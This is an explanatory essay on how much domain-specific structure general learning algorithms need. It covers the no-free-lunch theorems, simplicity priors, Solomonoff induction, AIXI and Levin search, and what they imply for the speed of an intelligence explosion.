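# How much domain knowledge general learning algorithms need, and what it means for the speed of an intelligence explosion

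## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve through data or practice instead of following rules that a person wrote out in full. Several of its methods work on almost any subject. A neural network is a large array of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, and gradient descent is the procedure that shifts each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers use this pair, with modest changes, to label photographs, translate between languages and play Go. But the systems that do those jobs well have usually also included a lot that is specific to one job, such as a network laid out for images or a simulator that contains the exact rules of a game.

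That pattern led to the claim that general learning algorithms perform well only when someone adds much domain-specific structure to them. The claim matters for how quickly AI could advance, because it bears on whether a better learning method would improve a machine at everything or only in domains where someone had also added that structure. "General", "much" and "domain-specific" each have several readings, so people who seem to disagree about the claim sometimes mean different things by it.

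### The terms, and a board game to try them on

Suppose someone buys a used board game. The box holds a nine-by-nine board, two sets of pieces and score sheets from past games, but no rulebook. The buyer wants to work out the rules and then win.

A general learner is a learning algorithm that people can apply to many domains with little change. The usual example is a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) that learns by gradient descent. It would process the score sheets much as it processes English sentences. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a stricter notion, in which the way the input is written down is essentially arbitrary for a system with no built-in knowledge of the task. We can test a learner against this notion by shuffling the 81 squares into a random but fixed order before it sees any position. A network that connects every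 input to every unit of its first layer will learn as well as before. A convolutional network, in which each unit looks only at a small patch of neighbouring squares, will do worse at most board games, because its layout builds in the assumption that neighbouring squares are related. The buyer would also do worse with the squares shuffled.

A universal learner is an idealised algorithm that provably learns every computable regularity, given enough data and computation. The standard example is Solomonoff induction. In the flea-market game, it would consider every computer program that could have produced the score sheets and combine their predictions of the next move, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, because some programs never finish and no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

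Both kinds of learner need an inductive bias, which makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Suppose the tall piece moves two squares on every score sheet, and no game lasted forty moves. The sheets fit the rule "it moves two squares", but they also fit "it moves two squares until the fortieth move, and three after that". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states that logic alone forces no relationship between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not, so any prediction rests on assumptions about structure. When a learner expresses those assumptions by giving each hypothesis a numerical weight before any data arrive, the weights are called its prior.

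Every learner needs a bias, but that does not make the claim trivially true, because many biases are not domain-specific. Domain-specific structure is anything supplied to a learner that fits one domain. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reproduces a list of useful biases that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up in 1980. The list includes factual knowledge of the domain, which is domain-specific, and a preference for simple and general explanations, which would help with the flea-market game, chemistry and a neighbour's odd behaviour alike. The claim worth testing concerns how far a learner can get with general biases and no domain-specific structure.

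Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It trades off against inductive bias, and *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) quantifies how much of that bias a task requires. Of all the hypotheses that fit the training data, some fraction also do well on new cases, and the required bias is the negative logarithm of that fraction. Suppose a buyer has to pick out a correct chess rule book using only score sheets from past games. If one in 1,024 of the rule books consistent with the sheets also predicts new games, the buyer needs ten bits of bias (using base-two logarithms) to choose a good one. If more sheets eliminate enough bad rule books that one in eight of those left is good, the buyer needs only three bits. A learner that reaches the same level from fewer games must therefore have more bias built in.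 That bias may be a general ability to learn well or prior knowledge of chess, and sample efficiency alone doesn't show which.

The chess player's advantage is a case of transfer, the change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. Transfer can be negative. For example, a chess player who assumes that the tallest piece in a new game must be a king may defend the wrong piece. Transfer can also supply a learner's bias. In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter (2019) observed that this bias generally comes from a human expert, as hints and rules of thumb, and showed that a machine could instead learn it from many related tasks in the same domain. His theorem bounds the number of tasks needed. One task is not enough, because the bias learned from it is likely to suit only that task.

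### Where domain knowledge gets in

A program for the flea-market game could receive knowledge of the game at any of the places below.

| Place | In the board game | In other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and input features | Units that look at neighbouring squares; an input that counts threatened pieces | Edge detectors for images; phonemes for speech |
| Data | Score sheets from strong players only | Text that specialists selected or wrote |
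| Reward and training environment | A simulator that enforces the rules and announces the winner | Programming exercises with automatic tests |
| Search and tools at run time | A routine that plays out legal moves before choosing one | A calculator, a database, a proof checker |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward, instead of from labelled examples. It practises in a training environment, which is a simulated task with automatic scoring.

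Work on informed machine learning, which *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) summarises, classifies domain knowledge differently, by where it enters the system: the training data, the set of hypotheses the system can express, the learning algorithm, or the final choice of hypothesis. The last of these is easy to miss. If a team trains fifty versions of a program and keeps the one whose play looks sensible to an expert, it has put that expert's knowledge into the program, even if nobody typed in any rules.

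An experiment that removes domain knowledge from one place must therefore also check what knowledge remains elsewhere. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, stresses that DeepMind's 2017 Go program reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, without handcrafted features or human games to learn from. This removed domain knowledge from the features and the data, but the program still had the rules of Go, in the form of a simulator that could return the exact result of any move and identify an undisputed winner as many times as needed. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Someone who buys a box of pieces without a rule book has no such simulator.

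Sometimes a learning method only moves the domain knowledge elsewhere. In Baxter's scheme, the expert no longer writes down the bias, but somebody still decides which tasks count as related, which takes some understanding of the domain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that defends a general-learning account of the mind, concedes that one can always smuggle innate abilities in through the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate how a message can get shorter when the recipient supplies more of the knowledge. One can convey *Hamlet* by sending the whole text, a compressed file if the recipient has the software to open it, a one-line download command if the recipient is online, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the recipient knows the play by heart.

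Sometimes a system learns the knowledge for itself. AlphaGo Zero was given none of the opening theory that people had developed over centuries, and it still worked out strong openings. This is successful general learning, and it shows that a system can have abilities its makers didn't build in. For each experiment that removes domain knowledge, we therefore need to ask whether the knowledge came in another way or the system learned it.

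### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim, which this report calls the impossibility version, is that no general learner is possible, even in principle. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) interprets the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning across all conceivable problems, to mean that "there is no completely general-purpose learning algorithm". The word "completely" matters because a learner could fail at most conceivable games, nearly all of which are patternless noise, and still master every game that people have ever wanted to play.

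A more modest version, the cost version, says that a general learner is possible but that nobody can afford the data and computation it needs. Domain-specific structure then reduces the amount needed. Universal learners fit this description. Ebtekar and colleagues note that Solomonoff induction matches every computable learner only up to constants, which become large when the other learner is a specialised method with background information. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* calls AIXI, a relative of Solomonoff induction that chooses actions as well as making predictions, "as dumb as a rock in any practical sense". A method that nobody could afford to run in 1990 may run on a rented machine today, so the cost version should specify a date and a budget.

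According to the shortfall version of the claim, present algorithms need so much help because they are mediocre learners, and better ones could be found. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended this version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that the human cortex proves such a thing can exist. Humans invented farming and rocketry with one brain design, which is small enough for the genome to specify and was not modified for either.

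Whether people are general learners is disputed. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argued that evolution packed the mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". If so, humans are no exception to the claim, because natural selection added the structure. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes nearly the opposite view, that nothing in the mind is innate except the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. It cites a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed the edge-sensitive features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. The experiment is good evidence that one patch of cortex can serve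 more than one sense, but weaker evidence that the cortex starts out with no assumptions about the world, since sights and sounds come from the same world and evolution had a very long time to fit the tissue to both.

Byrnes's version has also met a different objection. In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic pointed out that much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which a thirty-page guide could convey, yet reaching it took many years of research. A compact learner might exist but take a long time to find, or it might first appear in weak forms that people combine with what they already have. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, discusses how different a new learner would need to be from existing ones. It lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and a machine that matched people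 might well build on most of them. Such a machine would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one.

These versions require different evidence. The impossibility version depends on a theorem and on how well the theorem's assumptions match the real world. Testing the cost version means measuring how much data and computation a learner needs with and without the added structure. The shortfall version is harder to test because no experiment on existing systems can refute it, although building the better learner would confirm it.

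### Why an intelligence explosion depends on it

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research and producing better systems, which then do the next round of research. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means very fast self-improvement. The growth depends heavily on how many skills each improvement affects. Imagine that competence consists of a hundred equally important skills. Doubling performance at one of them raises the total by one per cent, while doubling the yield of a learning method behind all of them doubles the total. If AI must master each domain separately, a system that excels at AI research could still start the loop, since AI research is one domain, but its gains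 would reach medicine or manufacturing only as fast as someone gathered the data and practice those fields require.

"Someone" need not be a person. Byrnes contrasts three expectations about putting AI to work in a new field such as industrial design. Economists expect people to do a lot of research and development for each application. Many researchers who focus on language models hold a middle position and expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes expects the work to disappear, because a sufficiently good learner would pick up industrial design as a person does. His critic replied that the last two hardly differ in practice, provided the machines can learn the skill or prepare the training quickly and cheaply. Whether a given system can do so is an empirical question about sample efficiency.

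Three positions mark out the argument.

Hanson thinks competence consists mostly of many specific tools and a lot of accumulated content. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most of the value in any toolkit lies in its more specific tools, and he sees no reason to expect intelligence to be different.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. He argued that designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that let a machine discover such knowledge itself.

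Yudkowsky and Byrnes think that a compact and powerful learning method exists or can be found, and that whoever has it could advance very fast across many domains. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that architecture matters more than accumulated knowledge, while Byrnes argues mainly from the human brain.

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and Hanson would probably agree, but they disagree about how the complexity gets there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records a possibility between their views, that a very capable AI might end up quite complicated because a small set of learning algorithms made it so. If that happened, the many specialised parts in the finished system would not be evidence that anyone had to add them one at a time.

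## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and what they leave open

The impossibility version of the claim usually rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. The computer scientist David Wolpert published the best known of them in the 1990s. They concern supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with the right answers and must then predict the answers for inputs it has not seen. For yes/no questions, Wolpert proved that every learner scores 50 per cent on the unseen inputs when we average over every possible pattern of answers.

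### The theorem in miniature

Suppose the flea-market game has three kinds of piece (tall, round and flat) and each kind either can or cannot jump over other pieces. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules.

| Rule | Tall | Round | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jumps | jumps | jumps |
| 2 | jumps | jumps | doesn't |
| 3 | jumps | doesn't | jumps |
| 4 | jumps | doesn't | doesn't |
| 5 | doesn't | jumps | jumps |
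| 6 | doesn't | jumps | doesn't |
| 7 | doesn't | doesn't | jumps |
| 8 | doesn't | doesn't | doesn't |

The score sheets show the tall piece and the round piece jumping, but the flat piece never had a chance to jump. Only rules 1 and 2 fit these observations. The flat piece jumps under rule 1 but not under rule 2, so whichever answer a learner gives is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Any other pair of observations of the tall and round pieces would also leave two rules that differ only on the flat piece. So however a learner uses the score sheets, its answer about the flat piece is correct under exactly four of the eight rules.

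Larger problems work the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if there are n inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers to m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules still fit, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular answer to an unseen input. So 1/k of the remaining rules give each answer, the same share as before the learner saw anything. In their example, a rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and the learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but this is true of only one in nineteen of the roughly 288 quintillion rules that fit the data. For example, x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the numbers wrapping round after 18 as on a clock, also fits but turns 0 into 9.

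Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that on Wolpert's interpretation, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally justified. Engineers often use cross-validation to choose between methods. They hold back part of the training data, test each method on it and keep the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst.

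But the average treats all eight rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that pieces in a game tend to behave alike, so that rules 1 and 8 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. A learner that has seen the tall and round pieces jump, and guesses that the flat one does too, is right three times out of four. If it always assumes that the flat piece matches the others when they agree, and tosses a coin when they don't, it is right two-thirds of the time overall. A learner that assumes the opposite is right one-third of the time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general result that a learner's performance depends on an inner product of two lists, each with one number for every possible rule. Roughly, a learner does well if it favors the rules that actually occur.

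Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who observed that equal weighting describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert argued in defence that as many weightings of the rules favour method A over method B as favour B over A, so nobody may simply assume the weights that suit a favourite method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this makes the same kind of assumption at a higher level, by counting weightings equally instead of rules, and that Wolpert must justify it.

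The past success of simple rules cannot by itself justify unequal weights. Learning which rules are common is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem applies to it too. They imagine creatures that are each born with a fixed rule for turning numbers from 0 to 18 into numbers. Every day brings a test number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the original population was spread evenly over all possible rules, only one in nineteen of them survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Real evolution could do better because it started from an uneven mix of rules, since chemistry produces simple circuits more often than complicated ones. Some bias must therefore come before all experience, but it need not be about any particular domain.

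A weaker theorem, which doesn't use averaging, is that for every learner there is some task at which it does badly while another learner does well. The theorem is sound, but the successful learner in the proof can be one that outputs the right rule whatever data it receives. Similarly, a buyer who happens to believe the correct rules of the flea-market game before opening the box will beat any buyer who has to work them out, but this shows little about how well the game can be learned.

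### Simple rules and real data

If the theorem depends on equal weights, other weights might help a learner without tying it to one domain. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proposed favouring simple rules. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long. Lattimore and Hutter weighted rules by Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, and proved that some learner then does better than 50 per cent.

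Their proof uses a learner that has seen all but a few of the inputs. If every label so far was a one, the learner predicts ones for the rest. Otherwise it guesses in a way that does at least as well as chance. The rule "all ones" keeps a substantial weight however many inputs there are, because its program stays short. Rules that produce ones for everything seen so far and then something else lose weight as the number of inputs grows, because their programs must specify where the ones stop. So after a run of only ones, predicting more ones does better than chance on average.

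Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". It doesn't specify how far above 50 per cent the learner gets, and it applies only to a learner that has seen nearly everything. They also note that unequal weights don't guarantee an advantage, because all learners still perform equally well under certain symmetrical weightings.

They then described a stronger learner, which picks the simplest rule consistent with its training data. No computer can run it exactly, and even in theory it needs suitable examples. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, and the label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which gets the other eight wrong. If someone picks the examples by tossing a coin, the learner will very likely find the right rule.

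This helps in practice only if real data follow simple rules. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this by compressing two datasets with an ordinary file compressor, then shuffling the data and compressing them again. The combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

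| Dataset | Compressed as it stands | Compressed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the reviews were uniformly random, the chance of compressing them this far would be below 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. The shuffled column is more informative, since nobody thought product reviews were random. Shuffling more than doubled the compressed size of the text but increased that of the speech by only about 16 per cent, perhaps because a general file compressor misses much of the structure in sound.

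These figures describe inputs, but the theorem is about labels. To measure how far labels can be compressed, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a high probability, a coding scheme can store that label in very few bits. The total compressed size is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions, plus those needed to describe the network and the unpacking code. They first balanced the classes so that a network could not compress the labels just by learning that one answer was more common. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to write the labels out.

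They also proved that if the labels are random, a classifier that takes K bits to describe can save only about K bits in total, however many labels there are. With a million random yes/no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier could save about a hundredth of a bit per label.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested a learner whose bias did not suit its data. Convolutional networks are designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of records, on subjects such as airline delays, and turned each record into a single-channel image, with one pixel per feature and zeros in any leftover space. They trained small nine-layer convolutional networks on these images, although the pixels' arrangement had no meaning. The networks still predicted well on records not used in training.

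The researchers also calculated a ceiling on each network's error from how far the trained network could be compressed. For example, if a network compresses to 1,000 bits and trains on 20,000 examples, then with 99 per cent confidence its error on new data will be at most about 13 percentage points higher than its error in training. The ceilings were close to the measured errors, and the researchers concluded that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success. So an image network's bias is at least partly general. But a ceiling on error doesn't show how much better a method designed for tables would have done, and the cost version of the claim depends on that difference.

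Language models show a similar preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smaller ones did. Because GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, the researchers also drew 100,000 sequences from untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random settings. These too were simpler on average than random sequences. In the shortest sequences they examined, "simple" only meant repetitive, which is a small part of what makes a scientific theory simple. The researchers acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, and so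 fail at some problems that have short solutions.

### Who supplies the bias

These experiments concern biases that come with the network. In practice, an engineer also looks at the problem and chooses a suitable method, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert's interpretation leaves this step out. They distinguish a data-only learner, which takes data and returns a rule, from a model-dependent learner, which also takes a set of candidate rules that they call a model. Empirical risk minimisation, a standard model-dependent learner, returns whichever rule in the supplied set makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. For the flea-market game, a user might supply only rules in which every piece has one fixed move.

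Once the user has settled on a set of rules, the method combined with that set is a data-only learner, and the theorem applies to it. But the method is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in the set, given enough data for the size of the set. Guarantees of this kind also justify choosing cross-validation over anti-cross-validation. They don't show whether the set contains a good rule, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) holds that no set has a justification that would work whatever the world was like.

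So a method may be general because its users supply each domain's structure separately. But Goldblum and colleagues give reason to think that the amount they must supply can be very small, at least when measured in bits. An engineer who picks one of 100 million possible models for a job supplies fewer than 27 bits of information. A program could make the choice instead, by testing every model on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99 per cent probability, the best-scoring model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Goldblum and colleagues also mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits into 280 characters of code.

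They call the procedure impractical, since nobody could afford to train 100 million networks. Somebody would also have to invent the candidates. Domain knowledge that is short to write down can still take years to find. The number of bits in a finished design is therefore a poor guide to how much research it took, and the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much research is needed.

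### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras and later the ARC benchmarks, used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the theorem proves this, because no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. He thought that intelligence is always specialised for a particular problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

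Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His main example was a coin that might be biased. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to predict the next flip. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6.

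He compared Laplace's rule with others. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule gets close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred flips of the same coin, and it can also learn a bias of 0.07. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule's estimate for heads approaches one-third, but a person notices the pattern and predicts almost every flip. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

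By the theorem, none of these predictors beats chance across all possible sequences. Yudkowsky argues that they still differ in generality, given the kinds of sequence our universe tends to produce. The more general rules also lose little when there is no pattern to find. If a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of a thousand flips, Laplace's rule gives each flip's outcome, on average, a probability about 0.3 per cent lower than a rule that always predicts 50–50 does.

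Chollet had also asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on what kind of bias the brain has. The part that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 0.73 and cannot learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails counted in advance, which also starts at 0.73 but can reach 0.07 after another thousand flips. So built-in knowledge can help at the start without limiting what a system can learn later. He added that people at a console could probably learn to steer a robot octopus, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

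This reply defeats Chollet's use of the theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks. That is correct, but Yudkowsky could accept it, since he measures generality by the tasks that our universe presents. Chollet is still partly right, because Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to learn what the specialised rule contains from the start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this matters if the early flips are important to survival. The delay is trivial for one coin, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how long it would be for chemistry or medicine.

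### The argument from limited resources

A better argument against general intelligence is that generality may reduce performance. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong put it forward in 2014, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He called the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting", because we only need a machine to do well in most environments. But he wondered whether some broader restriction might always make a generalist pitifully weak next to a specialist.

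He illustrated this by scoring a mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplying the three scores to get its power. Suppose minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist gives the most power for that effort. Suppose also that joining a social specialist to a spatial one produces only (21, 21, 5), because the parts interfere with each other. The combination has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone.

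Armstrong made these numbers up to show that the idea is coherent. He still thought general intelligence was possible, and listed ways the restriction might fail, such as networks of specialists or a machine that is very good at writing specialised programs. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that evolution never produced specialised intelligences for chemical engineering or programming, and that one general-purpose species appeared first and then learned to specialise in both. Armstrong answered that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that human society took a very long time to become powerful.

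In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, use the cost argument to propose that AI researchers give up generality as a goal. They want the field to aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

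Goldfeder and colleagues repeat Chollet's mistake in part of their case. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AI that demand true generality. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this line of argument in December 2025, arguing that given enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. But nearly all the other functions have no pattern, and nobody wants to learn them.

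They also argue that a system with finite energy will do better on a few tasks than on infinitely many, because the energy available for each task shrinks towards zero. The reply to Chollet does not refute this argument, which would hold even in a very orderly universe. However, the argument assumes that the tasks have little in common. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a budget of 100 units of effort. If the tasks have nothing in common, a generalist can put one unit into each, while a specialist can put all 100 into one. If 60 units of the work are the same for every task (reading, say, or planning), the generalist does that part once and divides the other 40, so each task benefits from 60.4 units. The size of the specialist's lead depends almost entirely on how much the tasks overlap, and no theorem establishes that.

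Goldfeder and colleagues point to evidence that overlap between tasks can be low or harmful. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for its capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions. They add that some large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist system, unless it developed specialised parts internally.

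That exception matters a great deal for the speed of an intelligence explosion, because a system that develops its own specialised parts doesn't need people to design them. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton that hand-built domain knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows. They expect future engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, even though the system will still benefit from training on proteins alone. Their argument therefore allows for a single learning algorithm that people, or other AI systems, apply to one field after another. The algorithm would still have to be trained separately for each field, and the resources this takes would limit how fast its abilities could spread.

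## Universal learners: what they guarantee and what they cost

A preference for simple rules is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorems, but the theorems don't show how quickly a learner with that preference would learn. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, has a definite limit on its total error. This limit can be surprisingly low, but it doesn't account for computing time.

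### Prediction by every program at once

The procedure needs a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes it using programs written as bit strings. The procedure considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and then takes a weighted vote on the next symbol. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x).

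A program's weight is the chance that a series of coin tosses would produce it, which is 1 in 2¹⁰ for a ten-bit program. So M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when we feed it coin tosses instead of a program.

Suppose the score sheets of the flea-market game show a 1 whenever the tall piece moves two squares, and so far they read 1111. Infinitely many programs print a sequence that starts this way, but for simplicity we'll assume there are only four.

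| Output of the program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 6 bits | 64/4,096 | 1 |
| 1111, then 0 for ever | 10 bits | 4/4,096 | 0 |
| 11110, repeated | 11 bits | 2/4,096 | 0 |
| 1111, then 1 and 0 by turns | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 |

The programs that print a 1 next have 65 of the 71 units of weight, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 92 per cent. If a 1 comes, the two middle programs drop out and the probability of another 1 rises to 64/65.

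When the data follow a fixed rule, the learner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence, where K is the length of the shortest correct program. The programs' weights sum to at most 1, and whenever the weighted majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The shortest correct program never drops out, so the remaining weight never falls below that program's weight of 2⁻ᴷ and can halve at most K times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis by the AI researcher Jan Leike, gives the same limit.

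If chance plays a part, even a perfect predictor sometimes guesses wrong, so we measure error by the gap between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true one. The true process is among the candidates with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the length of the shortest program for that process. So the mixture gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives them. This costs it at most K bits of extra prediction loss over all time, and a standard inequality converts that into a limit on squared error:

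expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

Grau-Moya and colleagues give the limit as K × ln 2, because they count the error on both symbols. This limit holds for any process a computer could simulate, from a biased coin to a fluid in a pipe, and the learner needs no advance information about which kind of process it will face.

### The choice of machine

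But K depends on the universal machine. A law of chemistry might take 100 bits on a machine whose basic instructions include atoms and bonds, and 10,000 bits on one without them. The limits on total squared error are then about 35 and 3,466. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the first learner can make at most 138 such predictions, and the second at most 13,862.

Mathematicians usually treat this difference as minor. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* explains that one universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing machines alters K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. In the chemistry example, a translation program of 9,900 bits would be enough. That length is negligible over an infinite sequence but matters a great deal to a laboratory that can run only 500 experiments.

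Both learners are universal, so a universal learner can contain domain-specific structure. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can also change the odds of drawing each program without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a nonzero chance. They recommend favouring programs relevant to human tasks. An engineer could put most of a chemistry textbook into the prior this way.

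However, the constant may apply only once per learner. If the 9,900 bits define atoms and bonds, a second law can reuse those definitions. Fifty laws learned in one continuous stream of data might take 9,900 + 50 × 100 = 14,900 bits, while fifty separate learners starting from the bare machine would need 500,000. So the number of extra bits needed when starting without domain knowledge depends heavily on whether the learner keeps what it has learned.

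### From prediction to action

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to action with an agent called AIXI. Its candidate programs are possible environments, which take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that match its history and weights them by length as before. It then finds the plan with the highest weighted average of total future reward, allowing for what it may observe along the way, and takes the plan's first step.

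For AIXI, the choice of machine can do permanent damage. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable way of behaving, such as always advancing the tall piece, one can pick a machine that gives a large weight to an environment in which everything is normal until the agent does something else, after which the reward is zero for ever. AIXI then expects so little reward from deviating that it keeps advancing the tall piece. Since this environment looks normal as long as the agent conforms, the agent never sees evidence against it. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from conforming, because it then has little to lose.

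Leike's thesis describes two more bad priors. An indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed finite horizon, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. A Gödel prior stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

A pure predictor doesn't have this weakness. Its prior may lead it to make thousands of errors, but the data that would correct it keep arriving whatever it predicts. An agent's prior, by contrast, affects which data it collects. Leike and Hutter's priors show that an agent can be universal and still fail to learn even easy things, though these priors are artificial and a designer who wanted a sensible agent would avoid them. The bound for prediction therefore doesn't carry over to an AI that must choose its own experiments.

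### The cost of searching

No computer can run either ideal, but a computer can search through programs with a time limit. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a share of the computing time proportional to 2^−ℓ. It suits problems where the computer can check a proposed answer. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds after roughly 2^ℓ × t steps.

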